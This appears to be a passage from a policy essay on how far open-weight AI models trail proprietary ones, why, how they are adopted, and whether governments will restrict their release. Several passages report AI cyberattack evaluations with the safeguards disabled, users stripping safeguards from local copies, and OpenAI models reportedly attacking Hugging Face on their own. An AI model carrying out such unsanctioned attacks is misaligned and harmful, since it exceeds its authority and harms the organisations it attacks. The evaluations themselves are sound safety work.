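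In *Position: If open source is to win, it must go public*, Tan, Vincent and colleagues (2026) welcome the outcome that Ball dreads. They argue that open-source software worked because people could use, change and share it with ordinary computers. Doing any of these with a large model takes expensive hardware.

They therefore propose what they call public AI. Governments would pay for data, post-training and running the models as well as pretraining, and everyone would have the means to use and adapt competitive models. Institutions that answer to the public, such as national laboratories and universities, would host and maintain them. Governments would also encourage or require private companies to make commitments on openness and safety. Several members of the team work for organisations that promote or build public AI, so they have an interest in the proposal too.

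Researchers have already trained useful models on public computers. An international group trained the language model BLOOM on a French state supercomputer, and the non-profit LAION used German and Italian supercomputers to train models that connect images with text. European governments then supported separate models for Finnish, Swedish, Norwegian and other languages. Tan and colleagues acknowledge that this divided the money among so many projects that none had enough computing power for a frontier model. European projects increasingly cover many languages at once. But OpenEuroLLM, the largest current EU-backed effort to build open multilingual models, started in 2025 with a budget of about €37 million, a small fraction of the billions that Garman had in mind.

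Taxes can make companies that refuse to join a pool contribute, but only within one country. If a government pays for an open model, foreign companies can download it without contributing. China can accept this if cheap AI sells more Chinese robots, and a small country may accept it to have a model that handles its own languages well. Tan and colleagues mention another arrangement, which some countries have used to fund lighthouses. Any ship can see the light, but owners pay a fee, called light dues, when their ships come into port. A public body could release a model to everyone and collect a similar fee from the large companies that rent it out, much as Moonshot can under its licence for K3.

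## How far open-weight models trail, and whether the gap matters

A company can fund a free model that turns out too weak for competitors to build on. On 3 December 2026 Sebastian Raschka, who writes textbooks on language models, calculated that the best open-weight model was as capable as the best proprietary one had been three months earlier. Other recent estimates range from four to ten months, because researchers test different abilities and define the lag differently.

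### A lag that grows every day

*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) uses the Progress Index, a general score from the testing company Artificial Analysis. Artificial Analysis' *AI Trends* describes the index as an estimate from item response theory, a method used in exam design. The method estimates the difficulty of the tests and the ability of the models together, so models given different tests can be compared on one scale.

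Raschka measured each open-weight model's lag as the time from the first day a publicly available proprietary model had scored at least as high to the day the open model's weights were published. Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro on 4 November. It scored 337, a level Anthropic's Fable 5.1 had reached 64 days earlier. By 3 December no open model had beaten Kimi's score, so the lag had grown to 93 days. The best proprietary model by then, Fable 5.2, scored 368. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, scored 323, a level Anthropic's Fable 5 had reached 177 days before 3 December. A company that avoided Chinese models was therefore almost three months further behind than one that didn't.

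Earlier releases show no steady trend. Llama 3.1 was 71 days behind when Meta released its weights in July 2024, DeepSeek-R1 was 130 days behind in January 2025, and Kimi K3 was 95 days behind in July 2026.

An open model's lag grows by one day every day from its release until a better open model appears. If a model starts *L* days behind and its successor arrives *T* days later, the average lag is *L* + *T*/2. With a lag of 64 days at release and 100 days between releases, the lag climbs from 64 to 164 days and averages 114. With a year between releases, it climbs to 429 days and averages about 246. Both averages assume that no other open model gets closer to the frontier in the meantime.

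Frequent releases can matter more than strong ones. A developer that releases a model every 100 days, each 190 days behind, keeps its users 240 days behind on average, slightly better than a yearly release that starts only 64 days behind. The 100-day interval is realistic, since Moonshot published K3.1 Pro's weights 100 days after K3's.

Moonshot could release K3.1 Pro so soon partly because it did not pretrain a new model. The Kimi website describes K3.1 Pro as K3 with much more post-training, in which the model practised tasks from hundreds of fields. If developers can keep closing the gap this way, they will need expensive pretraining runs less often. One release is not enough to tell how many times the method will work on the same base.

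### Why Epoch AI and Mozilla get about four months

Epoch AI calculated that the best open model trailed the best proprietary model by an average of four months between 1 January and 28 May 2026. For each day, its researchers took the best open model then available and found the most recent date on which the best proprietary model had not been significantly better. They recalculated their index many times from random samples of the test results, and counted the proprietary model as significantly better if the open model came out ahead in fewer than 5% of the recalculations.

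This rule favors open models. When the researchers required the open model to score higher, as Raschka in effect does, the average lag rose to six months. Epoch AI's figure also includes the waits between releases, which a release-day figure leaves out. The period it covers ended before Kimi K3 came out.

The gap in ability over the same months averaged 8 points on Epoch AI's index. The best score had been rising by about 14 points a year since September 2024, as Epoch AI reports elsewhere, so 8 points is about seven months of progress. According to Mozilla, the gap had shrunk to 5 points by 1 September, or a little over four months. Most of the narrowing probably came from K3.

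Mozilla's own estimate in September was a lag of 4.4 months, but it used a different measure. METR times human experts on software tasks, then finds the length of task that a model can complete about half the time. Using METR's data, Mozilla calculated that this length was doubling every 5.5 months for proprietary models. A lag of 4.4 months is 0.8 of a doubling, so the best proprietary model could handle tasks about 1.74 times as long as the best open one.

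By the same calculation, open models' task length doubles every 3.9 months. The data aren't good enough to forecast when open models will catch up, though they would do so in about 11 months if both trends continued. METR had measured few open models, and the log in its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* lists none newer than Kimi K2 Thinking, which METR added in November 2025. METR also warns that its measurements are unreliable above 16 hours. Mozilla and Epoch AI both arrived at about four months, which is partly a coincidence.

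### Private tests, long tasks and expert work

Raschka notes that developers may have reached these scores earlier with unreleased models. This makes no difference to customers, who can't buy those models, although developers can use them to speed up their own research. A more serious problem for a company choosing a base is that scores on public tests can be inflated, because the questions or very similar ones end up in the training data, whether or not the developer intended it.

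Ihle and colleagues (2026), in *How far behind are open models*, compared open and proprietary models on nine public tests and eight private ones, whose questions are wholly or partly secret. For each test, they set score levels, usually five percentage points apart, and counted the months between the first proprietary model to reach each level and the first open one. Open models were 4 to 6 months behind on the public tests and 8 to 10 months behind on the private ones.

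Some of that difference may come from how people run private tests. To keep the questions secret, testers usually send them to an outside hosting company instead of a Chinese developer, and the host may run the model slightly badly. Ihle and colleagues acknowledge this, and that some developers may have had access to parts of the private tests. They still suspect that open models trail by even more in real work, because the large proprietary developers learn from more business customers and care less about test scores.

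*How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), found a similar difference between short and long tasks in computer security. The Chinese open-weight model GLM-5.2 did about as well on 70 short tasks as Anthropic's Opus 4.6, which was four months older. AISI also had models attack a simulated company network, a 32-step job that would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. There GLM-5.2 got only as far as Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months older. AISI treats the second result as weaker evidence because it has few such networks, and it can't tell whether the model lacked a particular skill or lost track of the task.

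Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reports that in October the newer GLM-5.3 was six to seven months behind in computer security. Open models were also about seven months behind on a visual reasoning test that uses photographs of half-assembled IKEA furniture.

Mozilla compares models on several kinds of demanding work. On GDPval-AA, a test of professional tasks, Anthropic's Fable 5 led Kimi K3 by 92 Elo points, which means winning about 63% of direct comparisons. When models had to find several facts hidden in a million-token text, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro succeeded 89% of the time and the open-weight DeepSeek V4-Pro 41%. K3 was much closer to Fable 5 on FrontierSWE, which tests the repair of real software, scoring 81.2 to Fable 5's 86.6. Most of Mozilla's comparisons use scores that developers published for their own models.

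A single model's standing can vary widely between tests. RedMonk found K3 just behind the leaders on one general index and tenth on the Vals Index, which tests longer practical work. On Cognition's FrontierCode 2.0, K3.1 scored less than half as much as Opus 5.5. The lag may have almost disappeared for a company that wants a base for website design, but it may be most of a year for one that wants help with long legal or security work.

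Researchers disagree on whether the lag is shrinking. AISI sees it narrowing in computer security, where it had measured a lag of 6 to 10 months for most of 2025. Ihle and colleagues think the general gap was smallest when DeepSeek-R1 appeared in January 2025 and has widened since. Epoch AI put the average lag at three months for the period from 2023 to October 2025, and at four months in early 2026.

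### Distillation

Open-model developers might catch up quickly because they train on proprietary models' answers, a practice called distillation. It is especially useful for tasks that a model can't yet do at all, because a model learns nothing from reinforcement learning when every attempt fails. If the model first imitates a stronger model's worked solutions, it may start to succeed occasionally, and reinforcement learning can then improve it further. The developer also avoids paying to discover which solutions work.

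A developer that relies on distillation can catch up faster but can't take the lead, because it can't start copying a stronger model until that model is on sale. If collecting the model's answers and training on them takes two months, the developer will always be at least two months behind.

American developers allege that Chinese developers have distilled their models on a large scale. OpenAI said in January 2025 that it had seen signs of DeepSeek distilling its models. In February 2026 Anthropic accused the Chinese developers DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. After K3's release, RedMonk called such accusations unsubstantiated.

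Outsiders can't check Anthropic's account records. Even if the records are accurate, they show that somebody collected answers but not how much any model improved by training on them. To measure the improvement, researchers would have to train the same model with and without the answers. Other public evidence is weaker still. DeepSeek's V3 model sometimes identified itself as ChatGPT, but it could have learned that from the many ChatGPT conversations people have posted online.

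Distillation has probably become less effective for AI agents, models that carry out long tasks with software tools. Interconnects' *What comes next with open models* argues that a competitor could once train on a proprietary model's whole answer. For coding agents, the most valuable training material is the practice environments and the instructions that go with them, which a developer can easily keep to itself.

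If distillation were the main reason open models keep up, they should trail by more on long tasks than on short ones, and AISI's results fit that pattern. But a shortage of computing power would have much the same effect, because reinforcement learning on long tasks uses so much of it. Interconnects reports that the leading Chinese developers complain constantly about this shortage. The public evidence therefore can't show how much the lag would grow if proprietary developers stopped distillation.

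### Use, production and revenue

Customers have been slower to adopt open models than test scores would suggest. In *The Latent Role of Open Models in the AI Economy*, the economists Nagle and Yue (2025) studied model use through OpenRouter from May to September 2025. Open models cost about a sixth as much as proprietary ones and scored about 90% as high on a test of graduate-level science, yet they handled only 21% of the tokens and earned 4% of the revenue. Advocates of open models were still quoting shares of 20% and 4% in 2026, which match these 2025 figures.

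Many customers chose a proprietary model even when an open one was cheaper and scored better on tests. Nagle and Yue estimated that switching in all such cases would have saved customers worldwide $24.8 billion in 2025, about 70% of what they spent. That estimate assumes that customers care only about price and test scores. In *Revealing the Hidden Economics of Open Models in the AI Era*, Nagle (2025) suggests other reasons to stay with a proprietary model, such as the effort of switching, trust in a familiar supplier, contractual protection and unease about Chinese models. Nagle advises the Linux Foundation, which promotes open models. Some of what he calls underuse may be customers correctly judging that the tests miss something.

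Use has changed a great deal since then. Mozilla reports that in August 2026, eight of the ten models that handled the most tokens on OpenRouter were open-weight, and seven of those eight were Chinese. According to Yicai Global's *Chinese LLMs Rank First in Call Volume on OpenRouter* (2026), six of the top nine models in the week to 22 November were Chinese, and they handled 111 trillion of the 210 trillion tokens. DeepSeek had the two most-used models. But EconoTimes' *Google Models Take First 2026 Spending Lead Over Anthropic on OpenRouter* (2026) reports that Google took the lead in spending from Anthropic on 30 November, and both companies earn their money mainly from proprietary models.

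Open models' share of revenue is much smaller than their share of use because their prices are low. If they handle a share *s* of the tokens at a fraction *p* of the proprietary price, their share of revenue is *ps*/(*ps* + 1 − *s*). Nagle and Yue's figures put this at about 4%. At the same relative price, open models with 60% of the tokens would bring in only 19% of the revenue, and they would need 86% of the tokens to bring in half. Newer open models have a smaller price advantage. RedMonk put K3 at roughly half the cost of Anthropic's Opus 4.8, and at half the proprietary price, 60% of the tokens would bring in 43% of the revenue.

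Token counts also exaggerate some kinds of use. OpenRouter's *State of AI 2026* (2026), a study of 3.1 quadrillion tokens, found that agents' share of tokens rose from 19% in December 2025 to 79% in November 2026. Agents use many tokens because they repeatedly send their instructions, files and earlier results back to the model. According to the Chinese news site 凤凰网's *OpenRouter年度报告* (2026), an agent's average request in October had about 86,200 tokens, compared with 3,500 for a request from an account that OpenRouter classed as human. In November agents accounted for 79% of tokens but only 54% of spending. A developer that wins the cheapest agent work can therefore gain a large share of tokens but a much smaller share of customers and revenue.

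Like other gateways, OpenRouter also attracts an unusual group of customers who can switch easily, which probably favours open models. Nagle and Yue estimated that the service handled just under 1% of the market in 2025. Its figures exclude companies that run open models on their own machines, but they also exclude chatbot subscribers and companies that buy directly from OpenAI or Anthropic. The leading developers earn most of their revenue from these direct customers, so OpenRouter's figures reflect the choices of flexible customers more than those of the whole market.

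Many developers who try open models never get them into a finished product. In a survey by Mozilla and the research firm SlashData, 79% of developers used open models, 71% used proprietary ones, and half used both. But open models made it into live products less often than proprietary ones, by 12 percentage points. Mozilla blames a lack of good tools more than a lack of money, because developers at larger companies had no more success with open models than those at smaller ones.

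When asked about the challenges of using open models, 27% of developers named the cost of computing, 26% named security, privacy or legal compliance, and only 17% named inadequate performance. A shorter lag would not solve most of these problems, though paying another company to run the model would solve some. The survey may understate the importance of performance, since companies with the hardest work may never have considered an open model. Mozilla also campaigns for open models, and its technology chief described the report as partly advocacy (Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind* cites an interview with TIME), but advocates had little reason to invent the low production rate.

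### Good enough or newest

A customer whose needs stay the same has to wait for open models to catch up only once, and can then ignore further advances at the frontier. A company satisfied with RedMonk's "good enough" standard, the best proprietary models of November 2025, had to wait five to eight months for an open model, depending on how strictly it applied that standard.

Such a customer can save a lot. On security tasks that both models solved every time, AISI found that GLM-5.2 cost $6.12 per task and Opus 4.6 cost $15.17. DeepSeek V4-Pro cost $0.28 per task, against $12.50 for Opus 4.5. Some people even prefer a weaker model at times. A programmer commenting on the analysis by Ihle and colleagues had access to Opus 4.6 but sometimes used a small Qwen model, because having to supervise it closely helped the programmer keep understanding the code.

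For customers who keep finding new uses for the newest models, no fixed level of capability is enough. Interconnects predicts that OpenAI and Anthropic will each be worth $2 trillion to $10 trillion within five to ten years, in a market dominated by a few companies, as cloud computing is today. It also predicts that the businesses around open models will earn far more in total, with the money spread across many companies. If both predictions came true, the forecast of a shared base could be right for most products and revenue, even though the most valuable companies kept their models proprietary.

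How much a lag matters depends on how fast spending grows. Suppose all growth comes from work the best models have only just become able to do. If spending grows by a factor *g* each year and open models are *m* months behind, then a share of 1 − *g*^(−*m*/12) of today's spending is on work that no open model can yet do.

| Annual growth in spending | Share out of reach with a 4-month lag | Share out of reach with an 8-month lag |
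|---|---|---|
| 8-fold | 50% | 75% |
| 4.7-fold | 40% | 64% |
| 1.5-fold | 13% | 24% |

The two higher growth rates are Todd's figures for the leading developers' revenue in 2025 and part of 2026. At those rates, even a short lag could prevent open models from competing for around half of the spending. The true share is probably smaller, because some growth comes from new customers who want things that models could already do, and public revenue figures do not separate this from growth due to new capabilities. If growth slowed to 1.5-fold a year, open models with the same four-month lag could compete for at least 87% of the spending, though many customers might stay with a proprietary supplier for the reasons Nagle gives.

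*Patience on AI* (Patience, 2026) reported in October that Anthropic's revenue growth, though still fast, had begun to slow. It also argues that open models do not have to win customers to limit what proprietary developers can charge. On OpenRouter, the average price of a million paid tokens fell from $0.88 to $0.14 between early January and late November 2026, and OpenRouter attributes 28% of the fall to customers moving to cheaper open-weight models. With a four-month lag, a developer has about that long to charge a premium for a new ability before an open model can do the same work.

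## Whether governments will allow the weights to be released

A free model can become a shared base only if governments let its developer publish the weights and let other companies use them. Some officials want to restrict both, because a model that writes good software can usually also help people break into software. Supporters of release often reply, as advocates of open-source software do, that open code is safer because more people inspect it.

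### Many eyes

The programmer Eric Raymond gave the argument its best-known form in 1997, when he wrote that "given enough eyeballs, all bugs are shallow". If thousands of people can read a program, somebody will notice each fault and somebody will see how to fix it. In his 2024 letter, Zuckerberg used much the same reasoning to argue that open models would be safer than proprietary ones.

In software, the argument holds better for fixing faults than for finding them. A flaw called Heartbleed went unnoticed for two years in the public code of OpenSSL, a free program that encrypts much of the web's traffic, because few people were reading that code. After researchers found it in 2014, a few new lines of code fixed it, and careful companies installed the fix within days. AI has since made finding faults much faster. *UK faces 'unprecedented rise' in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber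 chief* (Martin, 2026) quotes Richard Horne, head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), as saying that the Linux kernel project alone patched more than a thousand vulnerabilities in October.

For AI models, the argument holds for outside testing. Anyone with the weights can look for a model's weaknesses and publish what they find, whereas the developer of a proprietary model decides who may test it and how, as Nobel and colleagues point out. Some research is impossible without the weights, including some of the UK AISI Model Transparency team's work. Testers without the weights may also be able to run fewer tests. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), a joint study by UK AISI and the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), covers only a selection of tests because of how K3 was hosted before Moonshot published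 the weights.

The argument doesn't hold for repairs, because outsiders can seldom trace a model's fault, such as overusing the word "delve", to its cause. If testers find that a model leaves a security hole whenever it writes a certain kind of login page, its developer can train a corrected version but can't recall the old one from everyone who has copied it.

Old versions of Linux with known faults stay in use too. But a company that runs one mostly endangers itself and its customers, so it has a reason to update. If a model's fault is that it helps people attack computers, the people keenest to keep the old version are those who want to use it for attacks.

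A developer that publishes a model's weights permanently gives up the power to watch for misuse, ban users, improve the safeguards on every copy or withdraw the model, as AISI stresses. People who run a model on their own machines can also get round its safeguards, as CAISI warned when it assessed GLM-5.2.

### Attacks by AI models

In April 2026 Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete AISI's 32-step attack on a small, weakly defended simulated company network. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) describes a much harder simulation, with stronger security and no deliberately planted way in. The two OpenAI models broke into it on every run they completed, while the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol never did. *GPT-6.2 Astra 'blew through' the UK's hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of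 its runs, at a median cost of $168.

Nobody was defending the simulated network, and a setup error gave the models more initial access than AISI had intended. AISI had also switched off the models' safeguards, which makes the result a poor guide to what an ordinary customer could do with GPT-6.2 Astra, but a better guide to what people could do with an open model of the same ability.

No open model had shown that ability when AISI made its announcement on 1 December 2026. If open models stay four to seven months behind in computer security, as AISI estimated for GLM-5.2, one would show it between April and July 2027. With a ten-month lag, it would take until October. AISI cautions that its estimate doesn't predict whether open models will match the large jumps that proprietary ones have made since April 2026.

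Kimi K3's results provide a partial check. In July it completed the 32-step attack that Mythos Preview had first completed in April, so anyone could download a model with that ability less than four months later. But K3 succeeded in only one of ten attempts, while the two best proprietary models succeeded in six and seven. In another test, models had to turn 41 known flaws in part of Google's Chrome browser into working attacks. The leading American models took full control in 20 cases on average, and K3 in none. An open model may therefore complete an attack occasionally long before it can do so reliably.

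Occasional success can be enough for an attacker who can keep trying. If each attempt succeeds with probability *p*, the chance of at least one success in *n* independent attempts is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*. With a success rate of one in ten, that chance is 65% after ten attempts and 90% after 22. But ten runs are far too few to establish that rate, and attempts on the same network are unlikely to be independent. AISI's simulation also had no penalty for setting off alarms, whereas a real company might detect an early attempt and block later ones.

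Criminals already use open models. On 24 November the NCSC reported "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*). Attackers connect a model to software that security teams wrote to test their own defences, and the model then searches continuously for weaknesses. The NCSC attributed the falling cost of such attacks largely to this software, combined with "cheap, capable open models or illegal API resellers", who sell unauthorised access to models.

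This is weaker evidence for restriction than it first appears. The NCSC did not estimate how many attackers used open models and how many used resellers, so nobody can tell how many attacks a ban on new open models would have prevented. Attackers could also have kept using the models they already had. The NCSC found no new kinds of weakness behind the attacks, and thought good security practice would have prevented nearly all the attacks. Such practice would offer less protection against models that can break into well-defended networks.

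The lag between proprietary and open models gives defenders time to prepare. Suppose a company can use a new proprietary model to look for its own weaknesses as soon as the model goes on sale, and an equally capable open model appears four months later. If the company fixes what it finds within three months, it is safe from attackers who use the open model, but if it takes nine months, it is exposed to them for five. Faster repairs would therefore reduce the danger, as later open releases would, and would also help against attackers who use proprietary models.

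### The case for release

Defenders sometimes need a model that no supplier can restrict. RedMonk reports that when Hugging Face was attacked, proprietary models refused to help because of their safeguards, so the company turned to the open-weight GLM. The Decoder also reports that Hugging Face fought off the attack with the help of open-weight models, which it does not name, and says the attackers were OpenAI models acting on their own. OpenAI has acknowledged the attack, writing that Astra was not involved in "exploiting Hugging Face".

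A proprietary developer could solve this by giving trusted defenders a version that refuses less. But then the developer would decide whom to trust, and a company under attack at night might have to wait for approval.

The security researcher Joshua Saxe argues more broadly, in *Restrictive AI cyber policy around both closed and open models* (2026), that defenders far outnumber attackers, have more computing power and can check software with AI before releasing it. He thinks defenders have more to gain from AI because skilled attackers can already get into almost any organisation. He wants capable proprietary models to be widely available, with monitoring for abuse, and wants American developers to release more open models.

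When Saxe wrote in July, he could point out that AI had not yet transformed attackers' work, but the NCSC's findings in November weaken that point. David Chismon, one of the NCSC's technology chiefs, expects AI to help attackers more than defenders, at least in the short term, because automated defences are not yet mature enough to rely on. Saxe and Chismon could both be right if defenders eventually benefit more but adopt AI more slowly.

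Restriction also gives more power to the companies that keep their models proprietary. Konwinski, in *Concentration of power in AI is a risk, not a solution*, describes a policy that allowed Anthropic to secretly worsen its model's answers to users who seemed to be training a rival AI. Anthropic reversed the policy after criticism, but Konwinski thinks it should never have assumed that the decision was its to make. He accepts that advanced AI could help people carry out cyberattacks or make biological weapons, and does not want openness regardless of the risks. He proposes a well-funded research commons where scientists from many institutions could work on frontier models without joining one of a few companies.

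The risk of concentrated power doesn't mean every model should be open, because a government could reduce suppliers' power in other ways. For example, it could forbid suppliers to cut off customers who compete with them.

### The American debate about Chinese models

American officials had considered acting against Chinese models well before Kimi K3. Axios' *The secret Trump administration battle to fight Chinese AI* (2026) lists four ideas from 2025. The Commerce Department could put Chinese AI companies on its Entity List, which would in effect cut off American access to them without a licence, or it could use its powers over supply chains. Security agencies could issue a public warning. An executive order could let American companies host Chinese models only if they guaranteed security and accepted liability for any breach. Officials who feared that regulation would stifle innovation blocked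 all four.

Some of those officials had since left, but K3's announcement on 16 July 2026 revived the ideas. On 20 July Axios reported growing support within the government for a ban. The next day Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the government would examine whether Chinese developers had stolen from American ones, and threatened sanctions if they had (SiliconANGLE, *US Treasury Secretary Bessent threatens sanctions against Chinese AI model makers*, 2026). Officials accused Moonshot of copying Anthropic's Fable through distillation. A White House official also said that Moonshot had used banned Nvidia chips, but Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, disputed this (Stan, *White House*, 2026).

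The officials who made these accusations still defended open models in general. In Axios' *White House draws new AI line on China* (2026), Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, called legitimate distillation vital to open innovation and objected only to covert copying on an industrial scale. With this distinction, the government could punish particular Chinese companies without restricting open weights as such.

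On 24 July Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta and 22 other companies published a letter against "premature restrictions" on open-weight models. They argued that proprietary models are not inherently safe, because people can steal or misuse them and they can fail in ways outsiders don't see, and that relying on a few of them makes these dangers worse (杨, *黄仁勋首推、马斯克转发*). They wanted targeted legal and commercial measures against illegitimate distillation. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google did not sign at first (Constantin 2026, *Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta back open AI. OpenAI didn't*), but OpenAI and Google joined a day later. RedMonk counts 235 signatories by the end of the week. Many of them sell chips, computers or services to people who use open models, so their support is unsurprising. OpenAI's signature is more surprising, because a ban would have removed some of its cheapest competitors.

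By early August the White House had settled on a voluntary arrangement in which developers of proprietary models may submit them for government review before release. Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026) reports that the text explicitly leaves released open models unrestricted. Mozilla wrote in September that Washington had debated a ban and declined it, which was true of a general ban. But Axios described the treatment of Chinese models as "far from resolved", and the government could still use sanctions or the Entity List.

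*Trump administration reportedly reviving push to ban Chinese AI models* (Uko, 2026) says that downloadable weights could make an outright ban nearly impossible to enforce. That is true for criminals and hobbyists, who can hide a copy, but a shared base depends on companies that sell products openly, sign contracts and face audits. A ban could make most of these companies stop using Kimi without stopping any attackers from using it. Even without a ban, the threat of sanctions and questions from Congress may be enough to make companies stop, as with SpaceX's plan to explore dropping Chinese models from Cursor.

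Just Security's *Regulate, Don't Ban, Chinese AI Models* proposes instead that any model, wherever it comes from, should have to pass tests for risks from cyberattacks, biological weapons and loss of human control before companies can sell it. Open models would probably find these tests harder to pass. A proprietary model with dangerous abilities might pass because its developer can block and monitor their use, but an open model would have to lack those abilities because its users can remove the safeguards. If regulators applied the tests strictly, companies could still share a base, but it would be deliberately weaker than the best proprietary models in the tested areas.

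### Chips

The United States has since restricted the supply of computing power instead. Chinese developers had been getting round limits on chip exports by renting Nvidia chips in data centres abroad. A rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 requires a licence for advanced chips meant for data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies, as the law firm Morrison Foerster (2026) explains in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access*.

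According to unnamed sources cited in *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (The Business Times, 2026), Moonshot expects the time between its major releases to double to a year or more if it loses this access entirely. Releasing a model every twelve months instead of every six would add three months to its models' average lag, even if each one was as close to the frontier at release as before. Moonshot might fill some of the gap with further post-training, as it did with K3.1 Pro, but that also takes computing power.

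Unlike a ban, the rule doesn't require anyone to delete a model or stop using it. Cognition and Harvey can keep the products they have built on K3, but they may have to wait longer for its successor. The rule also leaves American developers free to release weights, so it could move the shared base towards models such as Amazon's Ergo. The effect will be smaller if Chinese chips can do the same work. SiliconANGLE reported in June that the Chinese delivery company Meituan had released a very large open model, which the company said it had trained on Chinese chips.

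### Europe and China

The European Union's AI Act of 2024 does not forbid the release of weights. It requires developers of general-purpose models to respect copyright, publish a summary of the training data, and give technical documentation to companies that build on the models and, on request, to regulators. Models with public weights and a free and open-source licence are exempt from the documentation duties but not from the other two.

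The exemption does not cover models that pose "systemic risk", and the Act presumes that any model trained with more than 10²⁵ calculations does. By a common rule of thumb, training takes six calculations per parameter in use for each token of text. Ergo uses 55 billion parameters at a time, so a model like it would cross the threshold at about 30 trillion tokens. The developer of such a model must test it for dangerous abilities, reduce the risks, protect it from theft and report serious incidents. The European Commission can also order a developer to withdraw or recall a model, but if the model is open, the developer can't retrieve the copies people have already downloaded.

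In guidelines from July 2025, the Commission said that a licence does not count as free and open-source if it restricts commercial use or sets conditions for companies above a certain size. By that standard, the licences of Kimi K3 and Muse Spark Open would exclude them from the exemption.

Under the same guidelines, a company that adapts a model takes on a developer's duties only if its own training uses more than a third of the calculations that went into the original. If it can't find out the original figure for a systemic-risk model, the limit is a third of 10²⁵. Harvey used about 216,000 chip-hours on Tenet. Even if every chip had run at its full speed of roughly 2.3 × 10¹⁵ calculations a second, the total would have been about 1.8 × 10²⁴, just over half of that fallback limit. European law therefore puts most of the burden on the supplier of the base model rather than on the many companies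 that adapt it.

China's main rules on generative AI, in force since August 2023, apply to services for the public in China. Providers must control their models' output, and services that could influence public opinion need a security assessment. The rules exempt companies that develop models without offering them to the Chinese public, so they do not directly limit the publication of weights for foreigners. Xi's endorsement of open-source AI in July 2026 makes new limits less likely for now. But China also requires a licence to export certain technologies. In 2020 it added content-recommendation technology to the list while the United States was trying to force the sale of TikTok, which gave Beijing a say in the deal. It could add model weights too if it came to see them as a military asset or a bargaining chip. Foreign companies would keep the models they had already downloaded, but might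 get no new ones.

### Encryption in the 1990s

The US government has tried to control the spread of powerful software before. In the early 1990s it treated strong encryption, which scrambles messages so that only the intended recipient can read them, as a weapon that needed an export licence. Phil Zimmermann, an American programmer, released a free encryption program called PGP in 1991, and it soon spread abroad over the internet. Prosecutors investigated him for three years and dropped the case in 1996 without charging him. The export rules did not cover printed books, so MIT Press published PGP's source code as a book. Volunteers in Europe later scanned a printed copy of a newer version to rebuild the program legally.

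Meanwhile, American companies had to sell products with weaker encryption abroad. The export version of Netscape's browser used a 40-bit secret key, which has about 1.1 trillion possible values. In 1995 a French student found such a key in eight days by trying values on the computers he had access to. The American version's 128-bit key would have taken him 2⁸⁸ times as long. Debian, a widely used version of Linux, kept its encryption programs on servers outside the United States so that American export law would not apply to them. Industry argued that foreign competitors would sell what Americans could not, and in January 2000 the government began letting anyone who notified it publish open-source encryption code freely. In 2015 researchers found that attackers could still trick many websites and browsers into using weak export keys.

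This history supports opponents of a ban, because controls on software that people can copy mostly restrained law-abiding companies, and programmers moved the work to places the controls didn't reach. Most of the best open models already come from outside the United States, so American limits on release would affect even less of the supply. The Biden administration seems to have accepted part of this argument in January 2025, when it issued a rule requiring licences to export the weights of the most powerful proprietary models but exempted published ones. The Trump administration withdrew the rule that May, before companies had to comply.

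The precedent is much weaker for future models. A competent programmer with an ordinary computer could write a strong encryption program from published mathematics, so the government had no scarce input to withhold. The successor to Kimi K3 will need thousands of advanced chips. The United States can't undo the release of K3, but it can restrict access to the best of these chips, which may delay the successor.

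The risks also differ. Strong encryption made it harder for police and spies to read messages, but it protected everyone else, and online shopping depended on it. A model that can break into a hardened network can do harm directly, so a serious attack with an open model could create much stronger public support for restriction than the government had in the 1990s.

Publishers of weights may also find it harder to win in court. In 1999 and 2000, two American appeals courts found that encryption source code was speech protected by the Constitution, although one of them later withdrew its decision for a rehearing. An important reason was that programmers use source code to explain ideas to one another. Nobody can read a model's weights that way, so the same argument may not protect them.
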